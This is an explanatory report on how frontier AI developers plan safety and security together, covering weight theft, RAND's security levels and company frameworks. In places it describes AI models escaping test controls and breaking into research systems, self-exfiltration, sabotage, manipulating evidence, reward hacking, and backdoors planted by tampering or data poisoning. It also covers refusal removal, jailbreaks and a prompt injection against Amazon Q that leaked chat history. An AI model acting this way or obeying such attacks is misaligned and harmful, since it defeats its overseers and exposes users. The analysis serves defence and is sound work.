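# Safety and security at frontier AI developers: why they are planned together and how powerful models are protected from theft and misuse

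## What safety and security mean for an AI model, and what there is to protect

An AI model is a computer program that learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by programmers. The most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, write software, answer expert questions and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI build them, as do Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba. All of these developers face both safety and security risks. Safety means preventing the model from causing serious harm, and security means preventing people from stealing it, tampering with it or using it without permission.

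If a student asks a chatbot about a virus before a biology exam and the model adds unrequested advice on making the virus more dangerous, that is a safety failure. Nobody attacked the model, and the fault lies in how it behaves. Now consider a model that never gives its users such advice. A thief breaks into the company's computers, copies the model and works on the copy until it gives the advice. This is a security failure because the company failed to protect the model, even though the same advice gets out.

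Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, distinguish the two by intent, so that safety deals with unintended harm and security deals with deliberate attack. A protection that works well against accidents may do nothing against an opponent who has studied it, as their example from computer networks shows. The sender of a message over a noisy line can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and the receiver recomputes it to see whether noise has damaged the message. But someone who deliberately rewrites the message can also compute a new checksum, so detecting the change requires a code that depends on a secret key.

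Other writers draw the line elsewhere. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, call a system safe if it is unlikely to cause harm, "whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". That brings the deliberate misuser under safety. The definitions collide over the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards ought to prevent. Lin and colleagues treat an attack of this sort as a security breach. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act, lists resistance to jailbreaks among the safety measures, and keeps the security measures for unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft. The wider meaning of safety is the handier one for a developer, since the same refusals and filters have to cope with careless users and malicious ones. (Whether the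 two fields ought to merge is a dispute of its own.)

### Model weights

An AI model's weights are the subset of its parameters that set how strongly each part of a large network of calculations affects the next. Before training, the weights are numbers that make the model output nonsense. A program feeds the model examples, measures how far its output is from the target, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous body of data. The trained weights hold what the model has learned, stored as numbers rather than as a list of facts or instructions. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

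Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to Bengio and colleagues. The size of the resulting file has nothing to do with that bill. It depends on how many numbers there are and how precisely the developer stores each one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 makes a good example because its weights are public. Moonshot's model card *Kimi K3* (2026) gives 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format, which is half a byte each:

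2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The actual download is slightly larger, about 1.56 terabytes according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here*, and fits on one portable drive. The developer spent its money finding the right values for the weights, and someone who copies them does not have to repeat that search.

A thief who copies the weights file needs two more things to use it, according to a study of how to secure model weights by RAND (2024), an American research institute. The first is the model's architecture, the layout of the calculations that use the weights. RAND considered this harder to keep secret than the weights, and thought a thief might be able to work it out from their structure anyway. The second is computing power. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) at 2024 prices, but that figure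 leaves out the need to assemble the machines first. iGeeksBlog reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, for Kimi K3. That is beyond a hobbyist with a laptop, but within reach of a well-funded company, a state, or a criminal group that can rent machines under a false name.

### What an adversary could take, change or abuse

The weights are the first asset to protect because so much else has gone into them. RAND's researchers argue that someone who wants to reproduce a model without its weights must gather the computing power, data and methods that its developer used, while someone who has the weights can skip all of that. The loss of weights is also permanent, since nobody can recall a copy. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights. However, RAND counted one case, arguably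 two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

An attacker who can change a model's weights, and not just read them, could alter the model so that it behaves normally until it receives a signal only the attacker knows. Secret changes of this kind are called tampering. Tampering may do more damage than theft, because the developer keeps serving the altered model to its own customers.

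Training methods and code are also worth stealing, because they help a rival build the next model. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts OpenAI's 2024 spending on computing power for research and development at around $5 billion. Only about $500 million of that went on the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and other research, and a competitor who learned what worked could get similar results for a fraction of the cost. Methods are also hard to guard. An architecture is little enough information for an engineer to memorize, and many people need to know it to do their jobs. Anyone able to alter the code unnoticed could affect every model the company trains with it.

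Developers have limited control over their training data because they collect much of it from public websites or buy it from commercial suppliers. A thief might still want the parts that a company has cleaned, selected or commissioned, and if the data include personal records, theft also violates the privacy of the people in them. Alteration is more worrying than theft. In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker has chosen. The attacker may not have to break into any systems to do this, because much of the data comes from the open web.

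Developers also need to protect the public service, which consists of the chatbot and the application programming interface (API) through which customers' software sends requests to the model. People can abuse this service without stealing anything. A user may jailbreak the model to get help with a weapon. A rival company may collect the model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, a practice called distillation. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes how three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of this in September 2026. An attacker may also knock the service offline, harming everyone who depends on it.

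Companies also run an internal service that staff use for research, programming and testing. It often includes unreleased models, and some of these deliberately have fewer safeguards. Testers learn little about whether a model could help make a weapon if it refuses to discuss the subject, so the European Commission's chapter calls for evaluators to have access to the version with the fewest safety measures. Someone who misused the internal service could therefore reach a model that is more capable and has fewer safeguards than any available to customers.

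Credentials are the passwords, cryptographic keys and access tokens that people and programs use to prove they are allowed into all these systems. A credential is valuable mainly for the access it gives, and its theft may go unnoticed for weeks. A token that lets a test program load a model may also let a thief load it, and a token with write permission may let a thief change the code or the data. Systems also store credentials for other systems, so an intruder who gets into one can often get into another.

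### Safeguards inside the weights and around the service

A commercial chatbot may refuse to help a user with a weapon because its developer trained it to. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers and mark the safer or more helpful one, and further training adjusts the model's weights to make answers of the preferred kind more likely. Developers also train models on known jailbreaks. Because all this training changes the weights themselves, even a stolen copy will at first refuse the same requests.

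A stolen model may not keep refusing harmful requests for long. Its refusals depend on the numbers that make up the model, and anyone who has those numbers can change them, for instance by training the model further on harmful examples. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, a Stanford lecture, notes that one published method needs no retraining and takes minutes on a consumer graphics chip. He counted more than 5,200 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, that were labeled as having had their refusals removed this way. Doing this to a model the size of Kimi K3 would require much larger machines, but a thief who can run the model already has most of the equipment.

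If a developer removes dangerous material from the training data, the model has less dangerous knowledge for an attacker to unlock. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this worked ten times better against harmful retraining than defences added afterwards. However, the model may also lose useful knowledge, in medicine for example, and a determined attacker with the right data could still try to teach it the missing material.

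A second group of safeguards sits outside the model, on the developer's servers. A classifier is a separate model that screens inputs or outputs and blocks or flags dangerous ones. Account checks establish who the customer is, and rate limits cap how much one customer can ask. Developers also monitor for suspicious patterns across many conversations. According to Stamos, OpenAI devotes up to 16% of the computing power that runs its models to a safety model that applies its policies as requests come in.

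These outer layers are far from perfect. Bengio and colleagues describe a public effort that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. But a developer who discovers a new jailbreak can protect every user of the service by changing the filters once, and can close the account of whoever used the jailbreak.

None of those safeguards is in the weights file. Somebody who runs the weights on other machines has no classifier to get past and no account to lose, and the developer can't see what they do. This is true of open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, from the day they are released. According to Stamos, a closed model has trained refusals plus filters, monitoring, rate limits and usage policies, whereas an open-weight model has only the trained refusals. Theft leaves a closed model in the same position as an open-weight one. It may be worse than an open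 release, because closed models are on average more capable and because a thief, unlike a legitimate company, has no reputation or licence to protect.

### Outsiders, insiders and the model itself

Outsiders have no rightful access to what they are after. They range from amateurs to the intelligence services of large states, and RAND's scale of five security levels is based on that range. Many get in by ordinary means, such as an email that tricks an employee into entering a password on a fake page. Better-equipped outsiders can use a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about and so have had zero days to fix. Installing updates promptly does not protect against a zero-day, because no update for it exists yet. Defenders of model weights most fear exfiltration by outsiders, which means moving data out of the systems where it should stay. The European Commission's chapter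 uses the word for leakage as well as theft, so it includes careless uploads.

Insiders, who may be employees, contractors or a supplier's staff, already have the access that outsiders want. They may abuse it for money, under threat or out of conviction. Strong login security does not stop them because they are authorized to log in. An outsider who signs in with an engineer's stolen password appears in the company's systems as that engineer, so defenders use many of the same measures against insiders and outsiders, beginning with a limit on how many people can reach the weights directly.

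The third adversary is the model itself. Developers now let models write and run code, use tools and work for long periods on the company's own network, which gives a model much of an employee's access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 several of the company's models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet during a test, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reports escapes from internal testing at Anthropic too.

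The European Commission's chapter classes such conduct as an insider threat, alongside dishonest staff, and names both self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out, and sabotage. Models and staff are comparable in their access, but the comparison is weaker elsewhere, since no employer can run a background check on a model, and hundreds of copies of one model may be at work at the same time. Lin and colleagues use intent to separate safety from security, but this doesn't settle where the July incident belongs. It was a safety failure because no human directed the break-in, yet the victims' servers were still broken into, as in a security failure. Developers can treat a model as an adversary without deciding whether it bears ill will, by building controls that hold even when the model's own actions work against them.

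## Why AI developers plan safety and security together

Frontier AI developers increasingly plan safety and security together, rather than leaving safety to their researchers and security to their IT departments. There are five main arguments for doing so, some much better than others.

### Stolen weights come without the outer safeguards

The filters, account checks and monitoring that prevent misuse stay on the developer's servers when a thief copies the weights, so they protect the public only while the developer controls the weights.

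Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, addresses misuse and theft together for models that could help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a model make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the developer's products or steal the model's weights.

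It is tempting to conclude that misuse prevention is only as strong as weight security, but that holds only for some adversaries. An attacker will usually take the cheaper route, so the difficulty they face is roughly

min(cost of beating the service's safeguards, cost of stealing and running the weights).

If an attacker can get what they want from a model by jailbreaking it for an afternoon, protecting the weights better won't stop them. Once the developer strengthens the model's filters, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive, so their security matters more. This is a good reason to set the budgets for filters and weight security together.

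Someone acting alone to misuse a model also rarely has the means to steal one of more than a terabyte from an AI company and then run it. The argument therefore depends on capable thieves, who might misuse the model themselves, sell it, or publish it for anyone to use. The argument is weaker where a comparable open-weight model is already available.

### Users attack the safeguards

An AI developer would need some security methods even if nobody could steal its models' weights. Someone who wants help with a weapon is unlikely to give up after one refusal. They will reword the request, break it into harmless-looking pieces, or try a jailbreak that worked for somebody else. A safeguard has to withstand people who are searching for its weak points, so its designers have to think like security engineers.

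Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, explain why ordinary safety training falls short here. Developers collect a large set of prohibited requests and train the model until harmful answers become rare across the set. Write w for the model's weights, x for a request, and L(w, x) for the harm that results. Safety training then looks for

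the w that minimises the average of L(w, x) over the requests the developer expects,

whereas security calls for

the w that minimises the largest L(w, x) that any attacker could bring about.

A failure that one ordinary request in a million would trigger adds almost nothing to a model's average failure rate, but an attacker who finds it can trigger it every time.

Recent evidence suggests that finding such failures is getting easier. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic paid outsiders to attack the classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and then ran an automated attacker on the same eight questions and three generations of classifier. The automated system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and classifier, and matched it in the other. It took one or two days, while the human contest took weeks to months. Anthropic built the system to find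 weaknesses in its own defenses, but a malicious group could build one too.

Plenty of harm involves no attacker, and Qi and colleagues warn against dismissing a safeguard because a determined opponent can beat it. A filter that stops only careless or lazy users still prevents real harm. Preparing for the worst case can also reduce performance in ordinary use. For example, adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs crafted to fool it, makes the model harder to fool but can make it less accurate on normal inputs.

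The argument shows that the people who build filters should borrow ideas from security. It is a reason for them to share a programme with the people who guard the servers only if theft and misuse are linked in the way described above, so its conclusion is narrower than people sometimes assume.

### A model with an employee's access

Developers have reason to treat a model with internal access as an insider, because access controls restrict what an account can do whatever its user's motives. A model that worked against its developer would act through the same kinds of account as a dishonest engineer, so some of the same limits should work on both.

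This idea has already changed what counts as AI security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, includes the containment of "potentially malicious AI agents". By January 2027, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and to have AI search them for worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". Its policy recommends dividing up internal access, reviewing code and monitoring activity to defend against sabotage by models, and recommends similar controls on staff, including the chief executive. Requiring someone other than the author to review new training code, for example, can catch a hidden change whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

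Other controls designed for employees work poorly on models. Fear of prison or of losing a career may deter an employee, but nobody knows how to deter a model in the same way. Review also works best when the reviewer is independent of the author. If one copy of a model writes the code, a second reviews it and a third searches the logs, a single flaw from training may affect all three. In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal (2026) compares this to common-mode failure in reliability engineering, where backups fail together because they share a defect. Anthropic says that once models do much of the research behind a risk assessment, its readers have to consider whether a model has manipulated the evidence.

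Access controls also do not correct a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developer intended). When the developer sells access to the model, customers connect it to their own files and accounts, where the developer's internal limits do not apply.

### Tampering can give a model dangerous goals

An attacker who tampers with a model's weights or training data can hide dangerous behaviour from testers by making it appear only in response to a secret signal. Safety tests are therefore convincing only if the developer can also show that nobody tampered with the model.

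Anthropic's security plans cover manipulation of training by attackers, insiders and AI models. A model might be able to manipulate training if the company used it to help train its successor. As a partial defence, Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether the outputs of its live service come from a specific set of weights. While developing it, the company began attaching cryptographic signatures to its internal token traffic, which have already exposed one extremely rare, harmless fault.

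A check like this can establish that the model in service is the one the company trained, but not that the model is safe. Dangerous goals may arise without tampering, when training rewards something the developers did not intend. Qi and colleagues give the example of a robot meant to keep a room free of mess that switches off its own vision so that it sees none. Locks and signatures would not help, because every part of the system is in its authorised state.

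Such flaws are also hard to find in the training data. Anthropic tried an extra review of a representative sample of the data and rewards from the later stages of training, but stopped running it routinely because it found nothing that existing checks had missed. The data may have been clean, or the review may have been unable to spot subtle problems.

### Theft may use up the time for safety work

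Suppose a careful developer is a year ahead of its rivals. It can spend some of that year testing its model and fixing the problems it finds before anyone else has an equally dangerous model. If a rival steals the weights, the developer loses its lead and has to hurry. On this argument, theft reduces safety even if the thief never uses the model to hurt anyone.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a similar point from one company's framework, that losing a model able to speed up AI research may affect "society's ability to adapt to and govern powerful AI models". But the company expects the speed-up to come from models working within a developer's wider systems, so a thief who took only the weights would gain less.

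A bigger problem is the assumption that the leader would use its lead to improve safety. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could not meet its own safety requirements. The 2026 policy no longer commits the company to meeting its full recommendations regardless of what competitors do. Anthropic reasons that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That may well be right, but it means even a developer with a lead might not feel free to slow down.

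Khlaaf and Myers West reject talk of a race altogether in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, written for the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation. They argue that supposed competition with China has become an excuse for putting AI into military systems sooner and with lower standards. Their criticism is of defence policy, but it also applies to weight security, because a company can cite its lead as a reason both to guard its weights and to rush out its next model. The argument about lost time is therefore the weakest of the five, and the other four do not depend on it.

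### How the pairing entered company policy

Anthropic's 2023 policy already grouped model theft and model escape together. It distinguished "deployment risks", which came from people using a model, from "containment risks", which came from merely possessing it. Containment risks included both the theft of a model that could help produce weapons of mass destruction and the escape of a model during internal use. The policy also set out levels modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set rules for handling dangerous biological material. Each level had containment measures for storing the model's weights and deployment measures for using the model.

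By October 2024, Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) had made "safety and security measures" a joint condition for training or releasing a model capable of catastrophic harm.

Other companies had by then accepted a version of the same idea. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to invest in "cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards" for unreleased weights, which the document lists among its best practices for safety, alongside testing models for severe threats. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that all sixteen also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. However, the promise to invest in security did not set a particular standard. Nearly two years later, the *International AI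 Safety Report 2026* found that some developers had committed to securing their weights against criminal groups and insiders, while others had made no public security commitments.

On 28 May 2024, a week after the Seoul commitments, OpenAI announced a board committee called the Safety and Security Committee (OpenAI, 2024). Its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June. In September the company made it an independent oversight committee of the board, led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024).

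Kolter told a reporter that the committee dealt with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", including both weapons and chatbots that damage people's mental health, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI (2025) gives the committee the power to delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. It seems to have used that power, since Kolter testified to such delays during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that follows OpenAI's restructuring. The OpenAI Foundation lists Paul Christiano as the committee's newest member. Anthropic had credited his work on scaling policies as an inspiration in 2023.

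Anthropic's current Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, has four headings. Security covers preventing the theft, sabotage and manipulation of models. Safeguards prevent dangerous use by customers and within the company. Alignment means that the models do not cause harm of their own accord, and policy covers proposals for governments. Anthropic says it publishes the goals together partly because many of them need work from departments that report to different managers, and a public deadline puts pressure on those departments to cooperate.

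### The UK institute's change of name

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks. On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute.

The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said that the institute's new name would reflect a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused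 on security from the start. Ten days later, Kyle added in a statement (UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025) that his department dealt with bias through other programmes.

In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that neglecting such harms could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the agency's decision a downgrade of ethics.

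The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) raised the problem of faulty models, leaving aside the merits of work on bias. If AI systems come to run water supplies or electricity grids, a malfunction could do great damage even without criminal misuse. On this view, studying only misuse is like worrying about who is flying an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. Khlaaf (2025), in a statement for AI Now, was concerned that under the institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science organisation, superficial checks "under the banner of security" could let through models that were not ready for military use.

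Birtwistle's objection holds up well. The government confirmed that bias was outside the institute's focus, and Kyle's claim that nothing would change is hard to reconcile with the remit Sunak had described. The fear that the institute would ignore faults in the models has proved less accurate. Kyle's statement to Parliament included risks "from the models themselves", and the institute's first grant fund then offered up to £200,000 per project for research that included keeping highly capable systems under human oversight and control, according to the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. Neither fact resolves Khlaaf's question about how rigorous the testing would be.

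### Objections to joining the two fields

Lin and colleagues want to define safety and security separately because the two problems need different experts, budgets and laws. For instance, a safety rule might require tests before release, while a security rule might require cybersecurity standards and a plan for responding to incidents. Vague terms make it easy to fund or regulate one and assume that the other has been taken care of. Lin and colleagues compare an AI system to a building, which can be structurally sound but still be burgled, or be well fortified but have faulty wiring. This is a good reason to use the terms carefully, but not to run separate programmes, and Lin and colleagues recommend managing the two together.

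Qi and colleagues also favour joint management, but they worry that one field will crowd out the other under a shared label. They counted 299 uses of "safety" in Meta's 2023 technical report on its Llama 2 model and five of "security", none of which concerned the security of AI. Similarly, although US medical device manufacturers already had to manage safety risks, the Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress passed a law on it in 2022.

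Translation adds to the confusion, since Chinese and Russian each use a single word for safety and security. Negotiators who agree on "AI safety" may later find that they meant different things. The distinction has mattered in nuclear diplomacy, where the United States often found it easier to share safety technology than security technology, because details of its security technology could expose its own weak points.

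Qi and colleagues propose stating both objectives explicitly within one programme. Anthropic's four headings do roughly this, although separate headings do not guarantee equal attention. In October 2026 the company retired its alignment goal while it considered which goals work best, leaving alignment as the only one of the four areas without a dated goal of its own. Anthropic still assesses its models' alignment and reports the results.

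Khlaaf and Myers West make a more hostile charge. They accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means using the vocabulary of safety engineering without its substance. In traditional safety engineering, society decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then show that a particular system stays within that limit in a particular use. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, which he took to be the risk of routine living. The most demanding standard that Khlaaf and Myers West cite allows a safety function to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed. Frontier safety frameworks contain no comparable figures. Anthropic's 2023 policy described the scale of catastrophe it covered as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it set no limit on the probability.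 The 2026 version replaces those figures with descriptions such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

The companies' best defence for not giving failure rates is that such rates suit parts that break at random. Nobody can give a stable rate for a jailbreak, because an attacker who finds one that works will use it repeatedly. A general-purpose model also has too many uses for engineers to analyse each in advance. These reasons explain the missing numbers fairly well, but not why the companies should judge for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Anthropic concedes part of this last point by recommending that third parties eventually decide whether a developer's case for safety is good enough.

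Singhal argues that what developers call safety is mostly security, because they write the rules for their own models and then check that the models stay within them. A gun in a locked safe is secure, he writes, but a society is safe from guns because of its laws, training and norms. Similarly, a developer could guard its weights well and then release a dangerous model to anyone who pays, and people could be hurt without any theft or tampering. Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can reduce real risks, so his argument doesn't justify weaker security. It does mean that someone has to review the decision to release a model separately from the security measures, as OpenAI's committee is supposed to do.

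Some security specialists raise a last objection, about national security. Politicians who talk about AI security often mean keeping American models out of Chinese hands, and these specialists worry that this directs money towards guarding a few companies' networks while the models themselves remain easy to manipulate. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model will read. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration against Q, Amazon's assistant for businesses, which better protection of the model's weights would not have prevented. Hidden instructions made the assistant produce a link that sent the user's chat history to the attacker when clicked.

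The strongest reason to plan safety and security together is that a developer cannot fully separate them on its own network. Its models read text from outside and have access to internal systems, so an outsider who can manipulate a model may be able to reach the weights. To prevent theft, the developer therefore has to make its models harder to manipulate, or at least limit what they can access. *AI Security Priorities* defines AI security broadly enough to include both tasks and mostly leaves national strategy aside. However, limiting access on the developer's own network does not protect its customers. A hospital that connects the same model to patient records still has a model that a stranger's document can manipulate.

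## Deciding how much security a model needs

A developer has to decide how much protection its model needs before it can choose locks, staff rules or network designs. That depends on how much harm a stolen copy could do and who would want one. A model that writes passable marketing copy needs the same protection as any other business secret. A model that could help somebody start an epidemic needs more, but how much more depends on whether the likely thief is an amateur hacker, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. Strong security also slows down the developer's own researchers, which is a reason not to apply the maximum to every model.

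Google DeepMind and Anthropic both describe their answers with the help of a scale that RAND published in 2024.

### RAND's classes of attacker

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and sorted attacks into five classes by the resources and skill behind them:

1. Amateur attempts, by hobbyists or by better hackers who send the same crude attack to thousands of targets.
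2. Opportunistic attacks by professionals who put in a moderate effort.
3. Attacks by well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
4. Standard operations by leading state hacking groups, which the most capable countries can run more than 100 times a year.
5. The handful of operations that those countries treat as top priorities.

RAND classified operations rather than the organisations that carry them out. The same intelligence agency might make a routine attempt on one company and an all-out attempt on another, so a developer may face a stronger class of attack from an existing enemy as its model becomes more valuable.

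The researchers then listed 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights. Some are common, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others include bribery, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's product, picking up signals computers leak as they run, and taking over the building by military force. RAND included an attack if there was evidence that it had been used, if several experts said it had been used secretly, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely.

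For each attack and class, the experts scored how likely a single operation was to succeed, from 1 to 5, against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counted as a success if it brought the thief closer to the weights, even if further steps remained. The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts disagreed most about bribery, break-ins and other methods outside ordinary computer security.

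A low score is less comforting than it looks, because attackers can try again. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

At 5% per attempt, an attacker who tries twenty times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once.

Eight of the 38 attacks scored 1, the minimum, for the three weaker classes of attacker but higher for states. A company defending only against criminals can reasonably choose not to defend against those eight. RAND also used the scores to set its security levels. It put the defence against each attack into the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it, then adjusted the lists with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case one failed.

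### The five security levels

Each level has a goal, which is the class of attacker it should stop, and a benchmark, which is RAND's estimate of the minimum measures needed.

A company roughly reaches SL1 by using a reputable cloud provider and turning on standard protections, such as regular updates and two-factor authentication. This should stop amateurs but few more skilled attackers.

At SL2, the company applies ordinary security measures thoroughly across all its systems. It keeps the weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks every copy, gives staff physical security keys and hires outsiders to look for weaknesses. This should stop most opportunistic professional attackers. RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders, although it considers them one of the biggest risks for a company at this level.

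SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, so the company has to assume that the attacker already has some access or knows of a flaw that nobody else does. It gives fewer people access to the weights, and those people work through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. An intruder should have to defeat two independent layers of defence.

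SL4 should stop most standard operations by states. At this level, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. For example, the company has to enforce limits on outgoing data in hardware, which may change how it sets up its data centres. RAND calls for four independent layers of security and expects SL4 to reduce convenience and productivity much more than SL3 does.

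SL5 is meant to defend against top-priority operations. The company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection except when the model is serving users, supervises everyone who enters, and maintains eight independent layers of security. RAND says that systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 currently impossible and thought that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it.

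The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about basic questions at higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. So when a company says it has reached SL4, specialists do not all understand the claim in the same way.

### What the scale leaves out

RAND's levels cover only the theft of weights. A company could reach SL4 and still have poisoned training data, a public service that anyone can jailbreak, or an engineer who takes its training methods to a rival from memory. RAND also assumed a foreign thief working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government if that government were willing to use force or legal power.

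RAND's security levels were not designed for a model that tries to copy itself out of its developer's systems either. Google DeepMind acknowledges this in a footnote to its framework but uses the levels anyway because it knows of nothing better.

The biggest problem may be the age of the scores, which reflect what the experts thought attackers could do in 2024. RAND treated access to large numbers of zero-days as a mark of state attackers. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model called Astra that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A criminal group with such a model might manage attacks that RAND expected only from states. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, so it is hard to say which side gains more. But the 2024 measures for SL3 may no longer stop every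 attacker they were meant to stop.

### What is known about real thefts

The public record contains leaks of weights but no confirmed break-in to steal them. The Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted began with copies the companies had already shared, Meta with approved researchers and Mistral with early customers. The *International AI Safety Report* reported no confirmed thefts as of December 2025, and none seem to have come to light since. The incidents that made news in 2026 were of other kinds, such as models escaping from tests and rivals copying models through their outputs.

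This silence is decent evidence against thefts by people who would publish the weights or sell them openly, because doing so would reveal the theft. It is poor evidence about a state that wants a model for its own research. The state has every reason to keep quiet, and the developer may not notice the theft because it still has its own copy. According to RAND, most intrusions by the most persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it consulted said that the vast majority of the major state attacks they knew of had never become public.

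Suppose the public would hear of a theft by a state only one time in ten. Then hearing nothing lowers the odds that one has happened by only a tenth, which is hardly any reassurance.

RAND cites breaches at organizations including American intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, which suggest that a good security team does not guarantee protection. The cost of developing hacking tools also gives AI companies little protection, because a state that already has the tools can reuse them on a new target for far less.

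### How companies turn capabilities into security requirements

A frontier safety framework names a capability threshold and the protection a model needs once it reaches that threshold. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that twelve companies had published such policies by December 2025 and that eleven of the policies covered the security of model weights.

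Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's levels directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, and its own security standard. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) uses RAND's scale for its recommendations to the industry and ASL-3 for the company's own commitments. ASL-3 is a set of misuse safeguards and security controls that Anthropic first applied to a model in May 2025. It is not equivalent to RAND's SL3.

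| Developer | Trigger | Security for the weights | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 | Commitment |
| Anthropic | Replaces the rare specialists needed to develop novel weapons of this kind | At least ASL-3; roughly SL4 for the industry | ASL-3 is a commitment, SL4 a recommendation |
| Anthropic | Automates the company's research, or doubles the pace of AI progress | Research projects on stronger security; roughly SL4 for the industry | The projects are a company plan, SL4 a recommendation |
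| Google DeepMind | Adds to the expected harm, at severe scale, from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | Has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3 | Recommendation |
| Google DeepMind | Can fully automate any Google team working on AI capabilities | SL4 | Recommendation to the whole field |
| OpenAI | High capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's High standard | Requirement |
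| OpenAI | Critical capability in the same areas | Not specified in 2025 | Requirement to halt development until specified |
| Amazon, as quoted by METR | Lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon of mass destruction | "Appropriate safeguards" | Commitment, with no level named |

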